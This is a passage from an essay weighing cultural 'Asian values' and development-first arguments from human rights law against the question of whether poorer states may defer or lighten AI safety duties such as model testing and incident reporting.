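In June, 171 states adopted the *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (United Nations, 1993) by consensus. Paragraph 5 repeats, almost word for word, the phrase about particularities that governments had used in Bangkok to qualify universality, but puts it in a subordinate clause as something to bear in mind. The main clause makes it a duty of states to promote and protect all human rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems". A government can therefore cite its culture when explaining how it protects a right,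 but not as a reason to leave the right unprotected.

An economic system is not the same thing as a level of income, so paragraph 5 leaves open whether poverty could be an excuse. Paragraph 10 deals with that. It affirms the right to development, which many poorer states had wanted, and accepts that development makes all human rights easier to enjoy. But no state may use its own underdevelopment to justify "the abridgement of internationally recognized human rights". The next sentence asks states to cooperate in removing obstacles to development. Paragraph 14 acknowledges that extreme poverty prevents people from fully enjoying their rights. The states thus accepted poverty as an explanation for poor results and as a reason for help, while refusing it as a justification for cutting rights back. (Human rights law does let states build up to some rights as resources allow, under the rule of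 progressive realisation.)

These paragraphs don't settle the question of AI safety duties, because the declaration isn't a treaty and the recognised human rights it protects don't include a right to have foreign companies' models tested. A government could ask for five extra years to set up an incident-reporting office without contradicting the declaration, but it could not cite poverty to justify letting an AI system decide whom to imprison without a hearing. In paragraph 11, however, the delegates warned that advances in information technology could harm people's dignity and rights, and called for international cooperation to prevent this.

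### The case as its authors made it

The best-known statement of the cultural argument came nine months later. Lee Kuan Yew, who had been prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, gave an interview to the journalist Fareed Zakaria, published in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* as *Culture Is Destiny* (Zakaria, 1994). Lee doesn't set out a formal argument, but his answers contain one:

1. In East Asia a person exists as part of a family, which is part of an extended family and then of a wider society. The family is the basic unit, and the state should not try to do what families do better.
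2. People can enjoy freedom only in an orderly society, so order comes first.
3. The United States has let individual rights expand at the expense of order, and has guns, drugs and violent crime as a result.
4. A political system that grew out of American assumptions will therefore not work everywhere, and Americans should not "foist their system indiscriminately" on others.

He used "East Asia" to mean Korea, Japan, China and Vietnam, and he denied that there was a single "Asian model". He admired much about America, including its open argument and accountable officials, but objected to its system as a whole.

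Bilahari Kausikan, a Singaporean diplomat, had made a more legal version of the case in "Asia's Different Standard" (*Foreign Policy*, 1993). He argued that fewer rights are truly universal than Western governments pretend, and that good government may sometimes need detention without trial or limits on the press. *An East Asian Approach to Human Rights* (Kausikan, 1996) develops this position. Kausikan accepts that murder is murder on any continent and that no country claims torture as part of its heritage, but he argues that beyond a small core, people still disagree about what rights mean. Britain, he writes, restricts press coverage of trials in ways that Americans would not accept, yet nobody concludes that British courts are unfair. He argues that Singapore should have the same latitude over caning, the death penalty and criticism of judges.

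Mahathir Mohamad, then prime minister of Malaysia, was more combative. In *The Voice of Asia* (1995), written with the Japanese politician Shintaro Ishihara, he described Western societies as selfish, irreligious and in decline, and saw no reason for Asians to imitate them. In 1996 he told European leaders that Asian values were universal, whereas European values were merely European. This implies that the West should change too, which goes further than asking for each culture to be left alone. The following year he called for a review of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, arguing that great powers had drafted it without understanding what poor countries needed. This argument is about poverty and power, and would apply equally to a poor country with no Asian traditions.

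Critics came to call Lee, Kausikan and a fellow diplomat, Kishore Mahbubani, the "Singapore School", as *Asia's Fate* did in The National Interest. The label suggests how narrow the group was. Singapore, a city-state, supplied most of the theory for the continent and worked to spread it. It asked the UN to circulate a speech by Mahbubani (1993) as an official document of the Vienna preparations.

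Their writings mix the factual claim that Asian societies rank the community above the individual, the moral claim that this ranking justifies different rights, and the political claim that outsiders are not entitled to judge. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others, so it makes sense to consider them separately.

### Do Asian societies put the community first?

The Indian economist Amartya Sen disputed the factual claim in a 1997 lecture, "Human Rights and Asian Values". He pointed out that Asia has about 60 percent of the world's people, who share no set of values that sets them apart from everyone else. Asian traditions include authoritarian writers, but also the emperor Ashoka, who had appeals for religious tolerance carved in stone across India in the third century BC. Another Indian emperor, Akbar, was defending freedom of worship in the 1590s, while the Inquisition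 was still trying heretics in Europe. Confucius, whom defenders of Asian values liked to quote on order, also advised telling a ruler the truth even if it offends him. Sen added that Plato and Augustine offer just as much support for authority. Picking only the liberal passages from Western history and only the passages favoring obedience from Asian history creates a contrast between the two.

The lawyer Yash Ghai, then at the University of Hong Kong, made the related argument in *Human Rights and Governance*, an essay in the journal Pravada, that Asia's religions cannot supply a single Asian basis for rights, whether narrow or generous. They embody different values, and each can be a conservative force in one place and a force for change in another.

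Lee spoke only of East Asia, which partly protected his argument, since Ashoka and Akbar tell us little about China or Korea. But Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who became president in 1998, answered him with East Asian examples in *Is Culture Destiny?* (Kim, 1994). He cited the Chinese philosopher Mencius, who taught some two thousand years before John Locke that a king who governs badly forfeits his mandate and that the people may overthrow him. He also cited Tonghak, a Korean religion whose followers believed that "man is heaven", which inspired nearly half a million peasants to revolt in 1894. Kim also disputed Lee's picture of self-reliant families and modest governments, noting that South Korea required every household to attend monthly neighbourhood meetings and that Singapore regulated chewing gum.

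Lee and Kim quote the same Confucian maxim, which runs from cultivating oneself, through ordering one's family and governing the country, to peace under heaven. Lee reads it to mean that society starts with self-reliance and the family. Kim emphasizes the last step, which he reads as a duty on rulers to work for the peaceful existence of all living things.

Some of Kim's history is weak. He praises the Qin dynasty for treating everyone fairly under law, but historians remember it mainly for harsh punishments. He also calls the old civil service examinations a guarantee of equal opportunity, though he notes that they were for an aristocratic class of little more than a tenth of the population. Old texts, however liberal, also can't show what people in Seoul or Hanoi want today, so Lee could be right about present attitudes even if Kim reads Mencius correctly.

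Later events are better evidence. Lee predicted that the political systems of Korea, Taiwan, China and Vietnam would change but not end up like those of America, Britain, France or Germany. South Korea and Taiwan now have competitive elections, independent courts and a critical press, and look a good deal like the countries on his list. China and Vietnam remain one-party states. Kim's forecast of flourishing democracy throughout Asia by about 2025 was also wrong, as soldiers seized power in Thailand in 2006 and 2014 and in Myanmar in 2021. But the four societies Lee named share much Confucian heritage and now have very different governments, so that heritage cannot have determined the outcome.

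The argument also lost much of its prestige when Asian economies crashed in 1997, because its appeal had depended partly on the belief that authoritarian rule speeds growth. Thompson (2004) writes in *Pacific Asia after 'Asian Values'* that the argument's decline helped bring down President Suharto in Indonesia but did less harm to the governments of Malaysia and Singapore, which were more economically developed.

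### Do different values justify different rights?

A Singaporean white paper on "shared values" made it an official principle to put the nation before the community and society before the self, as Times Higher Education's *Tigers, tigers spurning rights* recounts. Even if most people in a country do put family and society first, it would take a further argument to show that they should have fewer or different individual rights.

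Jack Donnelly, an American political scientist, argued in a 1999 essay also called "Human Rights and Asian Values" that no such argument works. People who value their families will use their rights with their families in mind, and people who prize harmony will criticise the government politely or not at all. A right to speak takes nothing from them. Removing it affects only those who want to say something unwelcome, whose values differ from the supposed consensus. A government has less need to enforce that consensus when more people share it.

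Donnelly also rejected the idea that human rights are a Western cultural export, since medieval Europe had no practice of human rights either. He argued that people came to need them when modern states and markets gained new power over individuals and weakened the older communities that had protected them. Asians now live with the same states and markets, so they need protection from the same dangers.

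That reply is strong against a government that wants to drop a right altogether. It is weaker in disputes about the limits of a right, and Donnelly allowed room for national variation in how states interpret and carry out shared rights. Much of what Kausikan defends concerns such limits. In 1994 Christopher Lingle, an American academic in Singapore, wrote in the *International Herald Tribune* about unnamed regimes in the region that used a "compliant judiciary" to bankrupt opposition politicians. A court convicted him and the newspaper of contempt and fined them. Kausikan answers American protests by saying that every country limits speech somewhere and that Singapore took its contempt law from Britain. He is right that limits differ, but this doesn't show that a fine for that article is an acceptable limit.

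Two political theorists working in Asia looked for a position between Donnelly's and Lee's. Joseph Chan of the University of Hong Kong argued in 1999 that Confucians can endorse human rights as a fallback. In a good family or society, people look after one another without demanding what they are owed, but when those relationships fail, the weaker party needs rights to rely on. Chan thinks this justification changes the scope of some rights. Confucians would value free speech more for exposing bad rulers and correcting mistakes than for expressing a person's autonomy, so they would firmly protect political criticism but give pornography only weak protection. Lingle's remark about judges would be protected as political criticism, so Chan's argument gives Singapore's government little help with the restrictions it most wanted to justify.

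Daniel A. Bell, a Canadian who has taught in Singapore, Hong Kong and mainland China, defended a larger role for local values in *East Meets West* (2000). He thinks they can affect which rights a society treats as most urgent when it cannot secure them all, which arguments for rights will persuade people, and which institutions are suitable. One of his examples is the duty to care for ageing parents. A 1995 Singapore law allows elderly parents who can't support themselves to claim maintenance from their children. Many people in Western countries would find that intrusive, but it gives parents an extra protection without taking any away from them.

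Most of the plausible cases of cultural difference, like this one and Chan's, concern the outer limits of a right or an extra duty. The ASEAN Inter-Parliamentary Organization's *Human Rights Declaration* took a similar position later in 1993. It described human rights as balancing individual freedoms against obligations to society and the state, and it reaffirmed the Vienna Declaration.

### May outsiders judge?

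The political claim doesn't depend on culture. A government could admit that its people want the same rights as the French and still tell France not to interfere in its affairs.

Kausikan gives the best defense of the argument. He imagines foreigners forcing Singapore to adopt a very liberal rule on speech, after which racial tension grows and the economy fails. He argues that the foreigners would not pay to rescue the country, so the choice belongs to Singaporeans, "because they bear the risks of such social experiments". He adds that if enough Singaporeans disagree with the government, they can vote it out.

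Under the fourth paragraph of the Vienna Declaration, however, the protection of all human rights is a legitimate concern of the international community. Donnelly argues that sovereignty protects a state from coercion but not from criticism. A state that has ratified a human rights treaty has also invited others to check whether it complies. Kausikan concedes that international law no longer leaves the treatment of citizens entirely to their own government, and asks only that foreigners confine themselves to gross violations.

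His argument also has a difficulty, because the people who bear the risk of a policy often did not choose it. A prisoner facing execution bears more of the risk of a mistaken verdict than the voters who support the death penalty. Kim wondered whether democracy had ever been given a chance in places like Singapore. If it hasn't, one can't treat the government's choice as the people's.

For AI, the premise about risk matters more than the conclusion Kausikan drew from it. When a Singaporean ministry uses a faulty system to allocate public housing, the people at risk live in Singapore, and his reasoning applies as well as it ever did. When a Singaporean company publishes an open-weight model that criminals use to attack hospitals in Manila, Filipinos bear part of the risk, so by his test they should have a part in the decision. He also insists that no country can claim immunity for its citizens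 abroad on the grounds that its norms are different. He meant Americans who break Singapore's laws, but the same principle would cover a Singaporean company whose model causes damage in America.

### Lasting difference and temporary delay

Anyone who argues for deferring duties until a country is richer has to identify something the country lacks while it is poor and will have once it is richer. Indonesia's delegate in Bangkok, S. Wiryono, did this when he asked how people can express opinions freely if they are illiterate. His reason would no longer apply once they could read, whatever their values.

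Lee's reason has no such end point. By the time of his interview, Singapore's income per person was higher than Britain's, and he didn't suggest that this weakened his case. He expected East Asian countries to modernise but remain different from Western ones. He even attributed some cultural differences to thousands of years of separate evolution, without offering real evidence. Treaty negotiators can't use a difference that old to set the year in which a duty should start.

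An exemption based on income would also cover different countries from one based on culture. A treaty that deferred duties for low-income states would exclude Singapore, whose officials made the cultural argument more forcefully than anyone, and cover Malawi, which did not make it. Japan and South Korea would be bound because they are rich, even if Lee was right about the Confucian family.

The Thai prime minister, Chuan Leekpai, came closer to a cultural argument for delay. Opening the Bangkok meeting, he said that human rights should "evolve at their own pace" if change was to be peaceful and lasting, The Independent reported. This is sensible for some reforms, since people may resist a rule that seems foreign to them. But the pace he had in mind depends on each country's politics and has no date or income threshold. Delaying a duty until then would be an exemption in practice, even if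 diplomats called it a deferral.

Someone could try to repair the argument by holding that values change as countries grow richer. Kim expected industrialisation to make East Asians more individualistic. Zakaria put a similar point to Lee, observing that Western elites had also once feared that too much democracy would destabilise society. A government might then ask for relief until its people come to share the values behind the treaty. But this version abandons Lee's claim that the difference will last, and makes the case for exemption depend entirely on economic growth. Its defenders would need to show that growth changes the relevant values, and explain why people should go without protection in the meantime.

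Bell makes a more careful case for delay. He is sceptical of any general trade of freedom for growth, but thinks a government may sometimes be justified in briefly curbing a particular right to deal with a particular problem. Outsiders who don't know the country may misjudge such a case, but the knowledge they lack is factual, such as how likely a riot is or whether a land reform would survive a court challenge. Applied to AI, this argument could support a two-year delay for a regulator that has no trained staff, whatever the regulator's culture.

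The cultural claim can support permanent variation in some duties, for rich and poor countries alike. Singapore, for example, limits speech about race, language and religion. It might reasonably want chatbots tested against those limits, while another country tests for something else. Such differences mostly concern local harm. They hardly justify varying a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because none of these writers suggests that his society cares less about mass murder. Kausikan's small core of rights, which every country must respect "irrespective of culture or development", would surely include protection against mass murder.

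Ranking the community above the individual is an odd reason for asking to do less about AI safety. Lee's favourite example was a Singaporean law that let police and customs officers demand a urine sample from anyone they thought looked drugged, and sent those who tested positive straight to treatment. He said that in America the person would sue. A government that reasons this way about its citizens would find it hard to explain why a company should be free to release a powerful model without letting anyone test it first.

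## The argument that economic development should come first

The economic argument for delay, unlike the cultural one, depends on something that a poor country lacks now and may have later: money. On this view, a government should first make sure that its people can eat, and turn to other rights and regulations once growth has paid for them. Scholars call this the *sequencing of rights*, which means securing some rights first and putting others off until a country is richer or more stable. The argument has five steps:

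1. People who lack food, clean water or basic health care have a more urgent claim than people who lack anything else.
2. A poor country can meet that claim for everyone, and keep meeting it, only if its economy grows.
3. Some rights and regulations slow growth.
4. Once the country is richer, it will be able to afford them.
5. It should therefore put them off until then.

The conclusion follows only if the delay really ends, and if the people who bear the cost of waiting also share in the growth. (Foreigners at risk from a country's AI usually don't.)

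### Who has made the argument

A government that wants to feed people and one that only wants to stay in power can both argue that economic development should come first. In 1969 Julius Nyerere, the president of Tanzania, told an audience in Toronto that a poor farmer's political freedoms were "much less real to him than his freedom to be exploited". Ignatius Acheampong, Ghana's military ruler for much of the 1970s, said that "one man, one vote" meant nothing without "one man, one bread". *The Full-Belly Thesis* (Howard-Hassmann, 1983) pairs the two quotations because the speakers had so little else in common. Nyerere was known for wanting to improve the lives of the poor, while Acheampong was a corrupt autocrat.

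China's government has the best-known official version of this argument. Its first white paper on human rights, in 1991, called subsistence the most important human right, and later papers describe subsistence and development together as the primary ones. Alston (2024) notes that Chinese white papers and action plans consistently put economic, social and cultural rights first. *Some Rights Are More Equal than Others* recounts that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, by contrast, gave economic and social rights equal status with civil and political ones.

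A related complaint is that rich countries industrialised before they accepted the limits they now urge on others. The economist Ha-Joon Chang argued in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002) that Britain and the United States grew rich behind high tariffs and then preached free trade. The history of rights fits the case for putting development first less well. Howard-Hassmann cites research on nineteenth-century Europe, where workers fought for the vote, a free press and the right to organise while they were still poor. In Britain in 1900, male life expectancy was 48 years and 130 of every 1,000 babies died, figures close to those for sub-Saharan Africa when she wrote.

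### Urgent needs and other rights

The American philosopher Henry Shue agrees that subsistence is urgent. In *Basic Rights* (1980), he defines it as clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care. He calls a right "basic" if people can't enjoy any other right without it. Subsistence is basic because starving people can't use a right to vote or to a fair trial. But he argues that protection from assault and murder is basic for the same reason, and that some liberties are too, including political participation.

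Shue's case for these liberties depends on what it means to have a right to something. A ruler can hand out grain without letting anyone complain, but people then eat only as long as the ruler chooses. A right to food requires a guarantee against the usual threats to the supply, and the government is often one of those threats. People therefore need some way to resist if the ruler stops handing out grain.

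Howard-Hassmann reached a similar view by studying eight English-speaking African countries. Between 1973 and 1975, Tanzania forced about two million people into new villages. Maize production fell sharply because hostile peasants refused to plant, and President Nyerere did not allow debate about the policy. In Ghana, Acheampong's government launched "Operation Feed Yourself" and imported heavy machinery while farmers lacked cutlasses, their basic hand tool. In 1978, 70 percent of farmers surveyed in the Ashanti region said they couldn't grow enough to feed their families. The government had jailed a former finance minister, J. H. Mensah, in 1975 for distributing a pamphlet that called for a debate on its economic policies.

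These cases make it plausible that silencing critics prolongs mistakes in food policy. They can't show how often this happens, because Howard-Hassmann had few freer countries for comparison. The main one was Nigeria, where soldiers overthrew the elected government on 31 December 1983, two months after her article appeared.

Nickel (2021), in *Linkage Arguments For and Against Rights*, offers a way to judge such claims. He distinguishes support that a right cannot do without from support that is merely useful to it. If free speech is indispensable to a right to food, anyone who wants people fed has a very strong reason to protect free speech. If it is only useful, they still have a good reason, but others can outweigh it. Nickel considers fair trials indispensable to free expression, because a government can otherwise jail its critics at will. Free schooling helps people take part in politics,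 but he thinks they might manage without it.

He also points out that Shue's argument is limited because it concerns the *full* enjoyment of rights. A right that a state barely enforces can do little to support other rights. For example, if Ghana had recognised press freedom but had no newspapers outside the capital, the recognition would have done little for farmers in Ashanti. Such arguments therefore work much less well in countries that protect most rights poorly, and many of the countries that might seek relief from AI duties are in that position.

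However, the same reasoning weakens the case for sequencing. Its defenders object to one right because it makes another harder to realise, and Nickel notes that rights interfere with each other more when states realise them fully, because they then use more money and staff. Few rights are entirely free. Shue argued that even protection from violence requires police, lawyers and courts, according to an article on Oxford University Press's blog. A national legal aid service could compete with rural clinics for funds, but Ghana would not have had to spend anything to leave Mensah alone.

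Poverty can also undermine political rights. Pogge (2002), in *Moral Universalism and Global Economic Justice*, argues that people who are malnourished, illiterate and preoccupied with survival can do little to help or harm their rulers, so their rulers have little reason to look after them. This is a good argument for spending early on food and schools, but a government can do that without banning newspapers. The urgency of hunger justifies putting food first only when it competes with another claim for the same money or staff.

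### Growth, hunger and political freedom

Growth usually reaches the poor. In a 2002 study of 92 countries over four decades, World Bank economists David Dollar and Aart Kraay found that the incomes of the poorest fifth rose on average as fast as everyone else's. In China, the largest single case, nearly 800 million people escaped extreme poverty in the 40 years after market reforms began, by the World Bank's count.

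But growth doesn't guarantee that people will eat in a bad year. Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed two to three million people, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence. In China, around 30 million people died in the famine of 1958 to 1961, by the estimate Sen used, during a drive for rapid industrialisation. Local officials reported inflated harvests and no newspaper could correct them, so the government kept its policies for three years. Sen argued that a government learns about hunger early from a free press, and that elections give it a reason to act.

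Sen's claim has limits. Malawi had an elected government in 2002, when a food crisis killed at least several hundred people. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher ordinary death rate caused more deaths every eight years than China's famine had. A free press seems much better at preventing sudden disasters than at ending chronic hunger.

The argument for sequencing also depends on the claim that political freedom slows growth. Its defenders point to South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and China, which all grew quickly under authoritarian governments. Sen objected that these examples were selective, and pointed to Botswana, a democracy that for decades had one of the fastest-growing economies in the world. Comparisons of many countries are more reliable than individual examples like these.

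In *Democracy and Development* (2000), Adam Przeworski and three co-authors studied 141 countries between 1950 and 1990. Democracies tend to be richer to begin with, so a simple comparison would confuse the effects of the regime with those of a country's circumstances. They therefore estimated how each country would have grown under the other type of regime, and found no difference in the growth of total income. In countries with incomes below about $3,000 a person in 1985 prices, where putting development first should matter most, total income grew at nearly the same rate under both types of regime. The population grew faster under dictatorships, so income per person rose more slowly.

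In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 percent in the long run. If that took 25 years, it would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. They studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and accounted for each country's recent growth, because countries often become democratic after a slump, which distorts simple before-and-after comparisons. The effect was similar at different levels of development.

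A 2008 meta-analysis by Hristos Doucouliagos and Mehmet Ulubaşoğlu gives reason for more caution. They pooled 483 estimates of democracy's effect on growth from 84 studies. Only 15 percent were negative and statistically significant, while 27 percent were positive and significant. They concluded that democracy has no direct effect on growth but helps indirectly, for instance through education and political stability. A larger meta-analysis in 2020 found a positive direct effect, about a third as large as that of education and skills.

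Economists disagree about whether democracy helps growth, but this research gives little support to the view that it slows growth. A dictatorship may still grow quickly, but people who give up their freedom for growth can't know in advance whether they will get China's record after 1978 or that of Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko, where people became much poorer.

Evidence on business regulation is more relevant to software testing than evidence on elections, and it gives the sequencing argument more support. In *Regulation and Growth* (2006), Simeon Djankov and colleagues compared 135 countries and estimated that moving from the quarter with the worst business regulation to the quarter with the best would raise annual growth by 2.3 percentage points. But their index, drawn from the World Bank's *Doing Business* project, gave credit for courts that enforce contracts and laws that protect investors,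 as well as for quick paperwork, so it measured the quality of regulation more than the amount. (The World Bank ended the project in 2021 after finding irregularities in its data.) A badly administered reporting duty could well slow growth, which is a reason to design the duty carefully.

### What would make "later" believable

Higher income doesn't automatically bring the rights a government has postponed. Przeworski and his co-authors found that growth did little to turn dictatorships into democracies, but did a lot to help existing democracies survive. In their data, no democracy had fallen in a country richer per person than Argentina was in 1975. Poor democracies are fragile, as the sequencing argument would predict, but a poor dictatorship may remain a dictatorship as it grows richer.

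Howard-Hassmann argued that the people who decide when to end a delay in political rights often benefit from it, and that growth gives them more to protect. In Malawi, President Hastings Banda showed off his large estates as an example of what Africans could achieve. Howard-Hassmann feared that if the poor had to wait for growth and redistribution before they got political rights, the redistribution might never come.

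China's income per person was around $350 when its government published the 1991 white paper, and by 2024 it was close to the high-income line. The government still gives priority to subsistence and development. It signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but had not ratified it by the end of 2025. No official text specifies what income would be enough, so nobody can show that China has reached it.

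A promise to start later is more believable if the government can't redefine what triggers the start. A calendar date or a World Bank income figure would be better than "when conditions allow". Somebody outside the government must also be able to act when the date passes. A treaty can also require preparation before then, such as having a trained official in place by the second year, because a state that has prepared nothing will have the same excuse at the deadline as it had at the start.

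Governments can postpone deadlines even when they are set in binding law. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* says that in June 2026, EU governments formally approved the Commission's proposal to delay the duties for high-risk AI systems, giving systems built into products until August 2028. Industry pressure, worries about competitiveness and a lack of technical standards all contributed. The EU is rich, has strong courts and gave itself two years' notice, so a poor government that misses its own deadline could fairly cite this example.

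A deferral tied to income could last for decades. The high-income threshold is about twelve times the low-income one. If income per person grew by 4 percent a year, which few countries sustain for long, a country at the top of the low-income group would need about 64 years to reach the high-income group. Because a frontier model may be out of date within a year, deferring a duty about such models until a country is rich would in effect exempt that country.

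### What AI could add to poorer economies

A government might argue that AI is the quickest way out of poverty, so slowing it would harm hungry people. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) claims that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions.

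The growth estimates are much more modest. In the *World Development Report*'s most optimistic scenario, AI raises the potential growth of emerging and developing economies in the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year. After ten years, their output would be about 8 percent higher than without that increase. A century of growth at 4.1 percent would multiply output more than fifty times, so the slogan can't refer to output. It makes more sense as a claim about particular services, such as medical advice in a district without a doctor.

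*Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI could raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by 0.2 to 2.1 percent over ten years. At the top of that range, output would rise by about 4 percent in total. At the region's current level of preparedness, output would rise by 0.2 percent, which the same team calls "little more than a rounding error" in IPS's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026).

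Estimates of AI's economic benefits are uncertain. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) reports that most studies concern rich economies, and that estimates of the gain in annual productivity growth range from 0.07 to about 1 percentage point. The few studies of poorer economies generally find smaller gains, partly because fewer people there do the office work that current AI helps with. About 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with 26 percent in low-income countries. The estimates would be too low if AI became good at manual work, or if people adopted it faster than earlier technologies.

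The obstacles holding poorer countries back matter more here than the exact size of the gain. In April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, against 0.7 percent in low-income ones. Differences in the kind of work people do explain only part of this gap. Schindler and colleagues blame unreliable electricity, patchy and expensive internet access, shortages of skills and computing power, and low investment. They also list weak governance, including data protection, cybersecurity and regulation. They don't list safety duties as an obstacle, but few African countries have had any.

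### What safety duties would cost a country that only uses AI

Malawi, a low-income country with an economy of about $11 billion a year, has no company that trains frontier models, so it would have nothing to test under a treaty that required states to have such models tested before release. It would still need a law, a contact point for other governments and a few people to pass on reports of serious incidents. The table compares an assumed cost of $1 million a year for these with what Malawi would gain from AI if the estimates for the whole region applied there, and with the budgets of two existing testing institutes.

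| Item | Amount a year | Share of Malawi's economy |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI after ten years, current conditions | $22 million | 0.2% |
| Gain from AI after ten years, best case | $440 million | 4% |
| Small reporting office | $1 million | 0.01% |
| Testing institute with the American budget | $15 million | 0.14% |
| Testing institute with the British budget | $90 million | 0.8% |

A duty to build a British-style institute would cost Malawi about four times what it can currently expect to gain from AI. The development-first argument is right about that duty, and no sensible treaty would demand it. The small office is more affordable, but its cost still matters because the government pays for it while the gains go mostly to firms and households. If taxes take 15 percent of output and the gain builds up evenly under current conditions, then for about three years the office would cost more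 than the extra tax revenue from AI. Malawi could reasonably ask for a short delay or for someone else to pay. An office of this size in each of the 44 least developed countries would cost $44 million a year, about half the British institute's budget.

Safety rules could also slow Malawi's growth by delaying the arrival of foreign models. If testing held back every useful model by six months, output would be about 0.2 percent lower in the best case for AI, and about 0.01 percent lower under current conditions. Those figures are probably too high, because many of the tools that the World Bank recommends, such as farming advice by chat app, don't need the newest models. An exemption for Malawi wouldn't prevent the loss, because the delay would come from tests in the country where the developer is based. Malawi therefore has little to gain from an exemption, but good reason to want a say in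 how long those tests take.

Duties about local harm cost more, since a user country may have many systems to check, but some of these duties protect subsistence directly. The *World Development Report* describes a 67-year-old widow who lost her subsidised grain because a government's AI system confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Investigators later found thousands of such exclusions. In a test in Bangladesh, a model that identified poor households from mobile phone data had an error rate about 20 percent higher than a more conventional method. Such a test can stop a government from buying the worse tool, which saves money as well as food. If relieving hunger is most urgent, checks on food-aid systems should be among the first duties a poor country takes on.

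Another difficulty is that, according to the World Bank, AI's benefits arrive slowly, as countries build infrastructure and skills, while its harms can spread as soon as a government puts a system into wide use. The Bank adds that visible failures destroy trust and slow later adoption. In its survey of officials from 58 economies, about 43 percent of those from economies in the poorer half of the income scale said that missing policies and standards held back their government's own use of AI. These opinions are weak evidence that regulation speeds adoption, but they count against the assumption that regulation must slow it.

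Many regulators could not do this work properly today. In a World Bank survey, 43 percent of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. The World Bank therefore advises countries with weak regulators to start with existing laws and voluntary international standards, then build up enforcement. This is also a form of sequencing, but it introduces inexpensive safeguards before the country becomes rich.

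Countries that build powerful models have a different concern because tests could delay their own companies. The tests themselves would cost little compared with training. Training a model just past the EU's threshold takes about seven million chip-hours, or $14 million at a rental price of $2 each. A $500,000 evaluation would add less than 4 percent. But a longer delay could cost a company more than the evaluation if a rival released first.

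It is also unclear whether poor people need their country to be at the frontier. The World Bank finds that most developing countries can benefit substantially from AI by adopting and adapting what others have built. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, warns that indebted governments have little room for costly AI industrial policies, and recommends better governance and conditions that let businesses use AI. An Indian company might still earn export revenue from a frontier model, and some of that could pay for clinics. But it is the people who need the clinics who have the urgent claim, and a government that wants to waive the company's safety tests on their behalf should be able to explain how the money will reach them.

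## Duties that may wait for resources in human rights law

Human rights law already gives poor governments more time to meet some of their duties to their people, so a state that asked for more time under an AI treaty would have a precedent. But the extra time comes with conditions that apply from the start, and the law has no general exemption for countries below a certain income.

### As fast as resources allow

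The UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), a treaty with more than 170 parties, covers rights such as work, food, housing, health and education. Under Article 2(1), each party undertakes "to take steps", alone and with international help, "to the maximum of its available resources", with a view to "achieving progressively" the full realisation of these rights. Lawyers use the term *progressive realisation* for this duty to move towards fulfilling the rights as fast as a state's resources allow.

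Suppose a country needs 10,000 more nurses and can afford to train 500 a year. It can be short of nurses for many years without breaking the treaty, but it breaks the treaty if it trains none, or if it trains only 100 a year without a good reason for stopping there.

The covenant sets no general deadline, but Article 14 sets one for planning primary education. A state that joins without free, compulsory primary schooling has two years to adopt a detailed plan for introducing it. The schooling itself may take longer, but the plan must fix the number of years.

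Progressive realisation is more like a lighter standard than a deferral, because the duty begins for each country when the treaty takes effect there and demands more as the country's means grow.

### What can't wait

A duty to do one's best is easy to evade. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a body of independent experts that reviews states' reports, tried to make evasion harder in *General comment No. 3* (1990). The comment isn't binding, but it remains the standard starting point for interpreting Article 2(1).

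The committee stressed two duties that apply immediately. A state must guarantee the rights without discrimination, and within a reasonably short time it must take steps that are "deliberate, concrete and targeted". A ministry that can't afford to pay benefits to everyone who qualifies may phase them in over several years, but if its software wrongly rejects more applicants from one ethnic group than from others, it must correct that now. Even when money is short, the state must monitor who is going without and plan how to reach them.

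The committee set a *minimum core* for each right, a basic level that every state must ensure even though the rest of the right may be achieved gradually. If a significant number of people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic education, the committee presumes that the state is in breach. A state that says it lacks the means must show that it made every effort to use everything at its disposal for those needs first. A very poor state might fail to provide the core and still comply, but citing its income per person isn't enough, because the committee will also ask how it spent its money.

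"Available resources" also include help available from abroad. By the same reasoning, a government that turned down a foreign offer to evaluate an AI model for free could hardly claim that it had no means of testing the model. The committee describes international cooperation for development as an obligation of all states, especially those able to assist, but does not say how much any rich state owes.

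There is also a presumption against going backwards. The committee wrote that "deliberately retrogressive measures" need the most careful consideration and a full justification. *Unwinding Retrogression* traces a doctrine often read as a ban on backward steps to that sentence. But the sentence allows backward steps that are fully justified, and that flexibility is useful for AI. A testing laboratory equipped for the models of 2027 may be of little use by 2029, and a finance minister who could never close it might decide not to open it. The government should be free to close the laboratory if it can show that it will get equally good tests elsewhere.

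### Rights that apply at once

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, also from 1966, does not let states wait for resources. It protects life, liberty, privacy, fair trials and free expression, among other rights. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004), duties under the Covenant take effect immediately, and a state cannot excuse a failure to meet them by citing "political, social, cultural or economic considerations".

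Some of these duties are expensive, but cost alone has never entitled a state to more time. A state must keep its own police from abusing people, protect people from abuse by private persons and companies, investigate alleged violations promptly, and provide an effective remedy. Fair trials require judges and interpreters. Privacy must be protected by law, so a government that can't yet pay for a well-staffed data protection authority still needs a privacy statute and a court that will hear complaints.

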